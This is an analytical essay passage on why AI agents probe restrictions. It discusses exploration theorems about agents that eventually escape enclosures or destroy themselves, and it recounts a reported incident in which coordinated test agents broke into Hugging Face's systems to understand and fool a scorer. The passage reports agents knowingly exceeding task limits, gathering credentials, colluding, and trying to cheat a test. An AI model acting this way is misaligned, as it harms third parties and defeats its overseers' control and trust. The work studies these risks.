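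Substitutes for testing a restriction are hardest to find when the agent is uncertain about the restriction itself. Suppose an agent thinks a locked door has an even chance of giving way if pushed hard enough. Pushing would give the agent 1 bit of information whether or not the door holds. If the door gives way, the agent has broken a restriction without wanting anything on the other side, as engineers do when they test a lock to destruction. A strength rating from the lock's manufacturer might make pushing unnecessary, but a new restriction may have no rating.

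Some restrictions are only rules. A "No entry" sign on an open door leaves the 20 rooms just as reachable, and none of the objectives has a term for permission, so a coverage seeker walks in. A learner that already knows what is in the rooms has no reason to enter them for their contents, but it may not know whether anyone enforces the rule, and it could find out by breaking it.

An agent that wants information only as a means has less reason to test restrictions than one that values information for its own sake. It tests a restriction only if the result could change what it does next. For example, a courier has a reason to check whether a door is locked if the alternative is taking the stairs.

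### Agents that must try everything

One theorem gives a reason to expect an agent to test restrictions even if it cares about neither knowledge nor control. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that explore as a means to reward. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and it never restarts, so a mistake can be permanent. Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out permanent mistakes by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other.

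The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything it has done and observed before step $t$. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the discounted reward it can expect from then on in environment $\nu$ if it follows policy $\pi$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could achieve from the same point. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment,

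$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to0\quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time goes to 0. Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position. An agent in a pit it cannot escape counts as optimal, because no policy would do better there.

Cohen and colleagues add an assumption, which they call No Heaven, that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. An agent may sometimes get the maximum reward, but it can't come to expect nearly maximal reward from then on.

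They then prove that the agent must "try everything". If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, the agent will carry out each finite, computable plan from that situation infinitely often. To see why, suppose it tries a locked door 1,000 times and then never again. There is a possible environment that is identical up to that point but in which the next try leads to maximal reward for ever. Nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes this environment from the true one. An agent that gave up on the door there would repeatedly fall short of the best available result by more than some fixed amount, so it would not be optimal. But the agent has to be optimal in every environment, so it cannot give up after 1,000 tries or any other number.

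The theorem follows quickly. Suppose that some plan has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of causing an event $E$ whenever a certain situation recurs. Then

$$P(E\text{ has not happened after }n\text{ tries})\le(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, this limit is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000. Since the agent never stops trying, $E$ is certain to happen eventually unless it becomes inaccessible, meaning that opportunities like this stop recurring. For weakly optimal agents, the exception is instead that these opportunities stop recurring regularly.

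Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's destruction. An agent that explores this much will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

$E$ could also be the agent's escape from an enclosure. If the agent keeps getting chances to escape, each with at least some fixed probability of success above zero, it will eventually get out. Guards can prevent this by strengthening the door after each attempt. If the chance of success falls from ¼ to ⅛ to 1/16 and so on, the agent has at most an even chance of ever escaping, even with unlimited attempts.

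The theorem does not show that the agent wants to escape. It applies equally to events such as "the agent hands its keys to a guard" and "the agent gives away its last battery". An agent that sought control would favour escaping over giving up its keys. This agent tries both because it cannot rule out that doing either once more would lead to endless reward. Cohen and colleagues describe the destruction of their agents as "accidental and resulting from exploration", and an agent that valued control would have a strong reason to avoid being destroyed. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question.

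The theorem also does not cover an agent whose final goal is information, because that agent is not trying to become optimal at earning reward. The agent has a reason to protect itself, but it might still destroy itself by accident.

Two of the agents the theorem covers, BayesExp and Inq, use information gain to decide when and how to explore. They start with finite uncertainty, so they explore less and less over time. They never stop completely, because a finite amount of information can be spread over infinitely many tries, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1.

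Being optimal in every computable environment is an extreme requirement, and an agent can act sensibly without meeting it. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs about all computable environments, does not meet it and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of ½. The risky action has an even chance of never giving any reward, and otherwise gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Trying again then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent does better with the safe action. An agent like this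 might try a door a few times early on and then ignore it.

Another option is to let somebody else explore. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores by handing control to a mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control goes to 0. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that inflicted a large penalty for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps. On average, it earned more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

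Mentee therefore gets much of the benefit of exploring without running into every limit itself. This protection depends on how good the mentor is, and it covers only exploration. Cohen and colleagues point out that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalised badly from what it had learned.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test asked each agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software, and a program called the scorer decided whether the agent had passed. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the research nonprofit METR published in August, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating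 with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and less by a wish to steal the answers.

The agents had a practical reason to want this information. The developers of the test estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and many of the agents had one of these. They had already worked out the answers that the scorer would accept. But they believed it would also check how they had obtained those answers and fail them for cheating, so they wanted to know how the check worked in order to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check. If the agents had known this, they could have submitted their answers and passed, although they would still have been cheating.

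The information was therefore a means to passing the test. The case shows how an agent can break a restriction to get information, an extreme form of intervening to obtain it, even when resources are not its main aim. But it is poor evidence about agents that value information for its own sake. When a search of Hugging Face's systems found no connection to the test, one of the agents that had been organising the wider effort to cheat appeared to lose interest in the attack, whereas a curious agent might have kept exploring. Wijk and colleagues caution that this agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. They also mention an agent that gave "intellectual value" as a reason for doing work that did not help with its own task. This is the closest example of curiosity in their account, but the agent also said the work might help another agent.

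OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* also links the intrusion to the task, attributing it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard problems. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who denied that the system had "gone rogue" and said it had found a way to cheat at its task. Woodward spoke in July, before METR's investigation, but his description of the motive fits METR's findings. It leaves out that the agents often recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside what the task allowed, and that most of those agents knowingly carried on.

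The evidence about motives is less precise than it looks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack at its busiest hour, and most agents had several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
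| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |

When the system, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. They worry that GPT-5.6 Sol may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably, because it was one of the models that took part in the attack.

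The labels also combine goals that need to be separated here. An agent that wanted to read how the scorer worked was seeking information, while one that wanted direct access to the scorer may have been seeking control of its own grade. "Infrastructure or credentials" covers both computers, which are resources, and passwords, which are information. So METR's finding does not show that the agents were indifferent to resources, though it makes resources an unlikely main motive.

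### Whether unauthorised access is itself power

The opposing reading is that an agent gains power when it gets access to somebody else's computers, whatever it wanted the access for. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, which appeared before METR's report, argues that training an AI to succeed at tasks gives it goals at several levels. It would want to succeed at the task in front of it, but also "to gain capabilities that made it more successful in general". METR's report contains some support for this. Many agents shared tools and discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to the whole group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the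 way to full-blown AI takeover".

This reading is right about the immediate effect of getting in. A learner that forces the door to see 20 unknown rooms also gains 2.58 bits of control, even though its objective gives it no credit for them, and the owner has a broken door in either case. An agent that broke in for information can also use its access later for things it had not planned to do.

It is less clear that the agents ended up with more power. By Tarsney's definition, an agent gains power if it keeps all its old options and adds new ones, but an intrusion can lead other people to take options away. Hugging Face locked the agents out within days, and OpenAI later deactivated the model that accounted for about 95% of them. If the agents were seeking lasting power, they chose a poor way to get it, though an agent can want power and misjudge how to get it.

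An experiment could help separate the two motives by telling agents accurately how the scorer works while keeping the same unauthorised access available. The tasks would have to be solvable, so that no agent needed to tamper with the scorer to pass. Agents that had only wanted to understand the scorer should then not use the access. If many still broke in and collected credentials, the wish to understand the scorer could not explain their behaviour.
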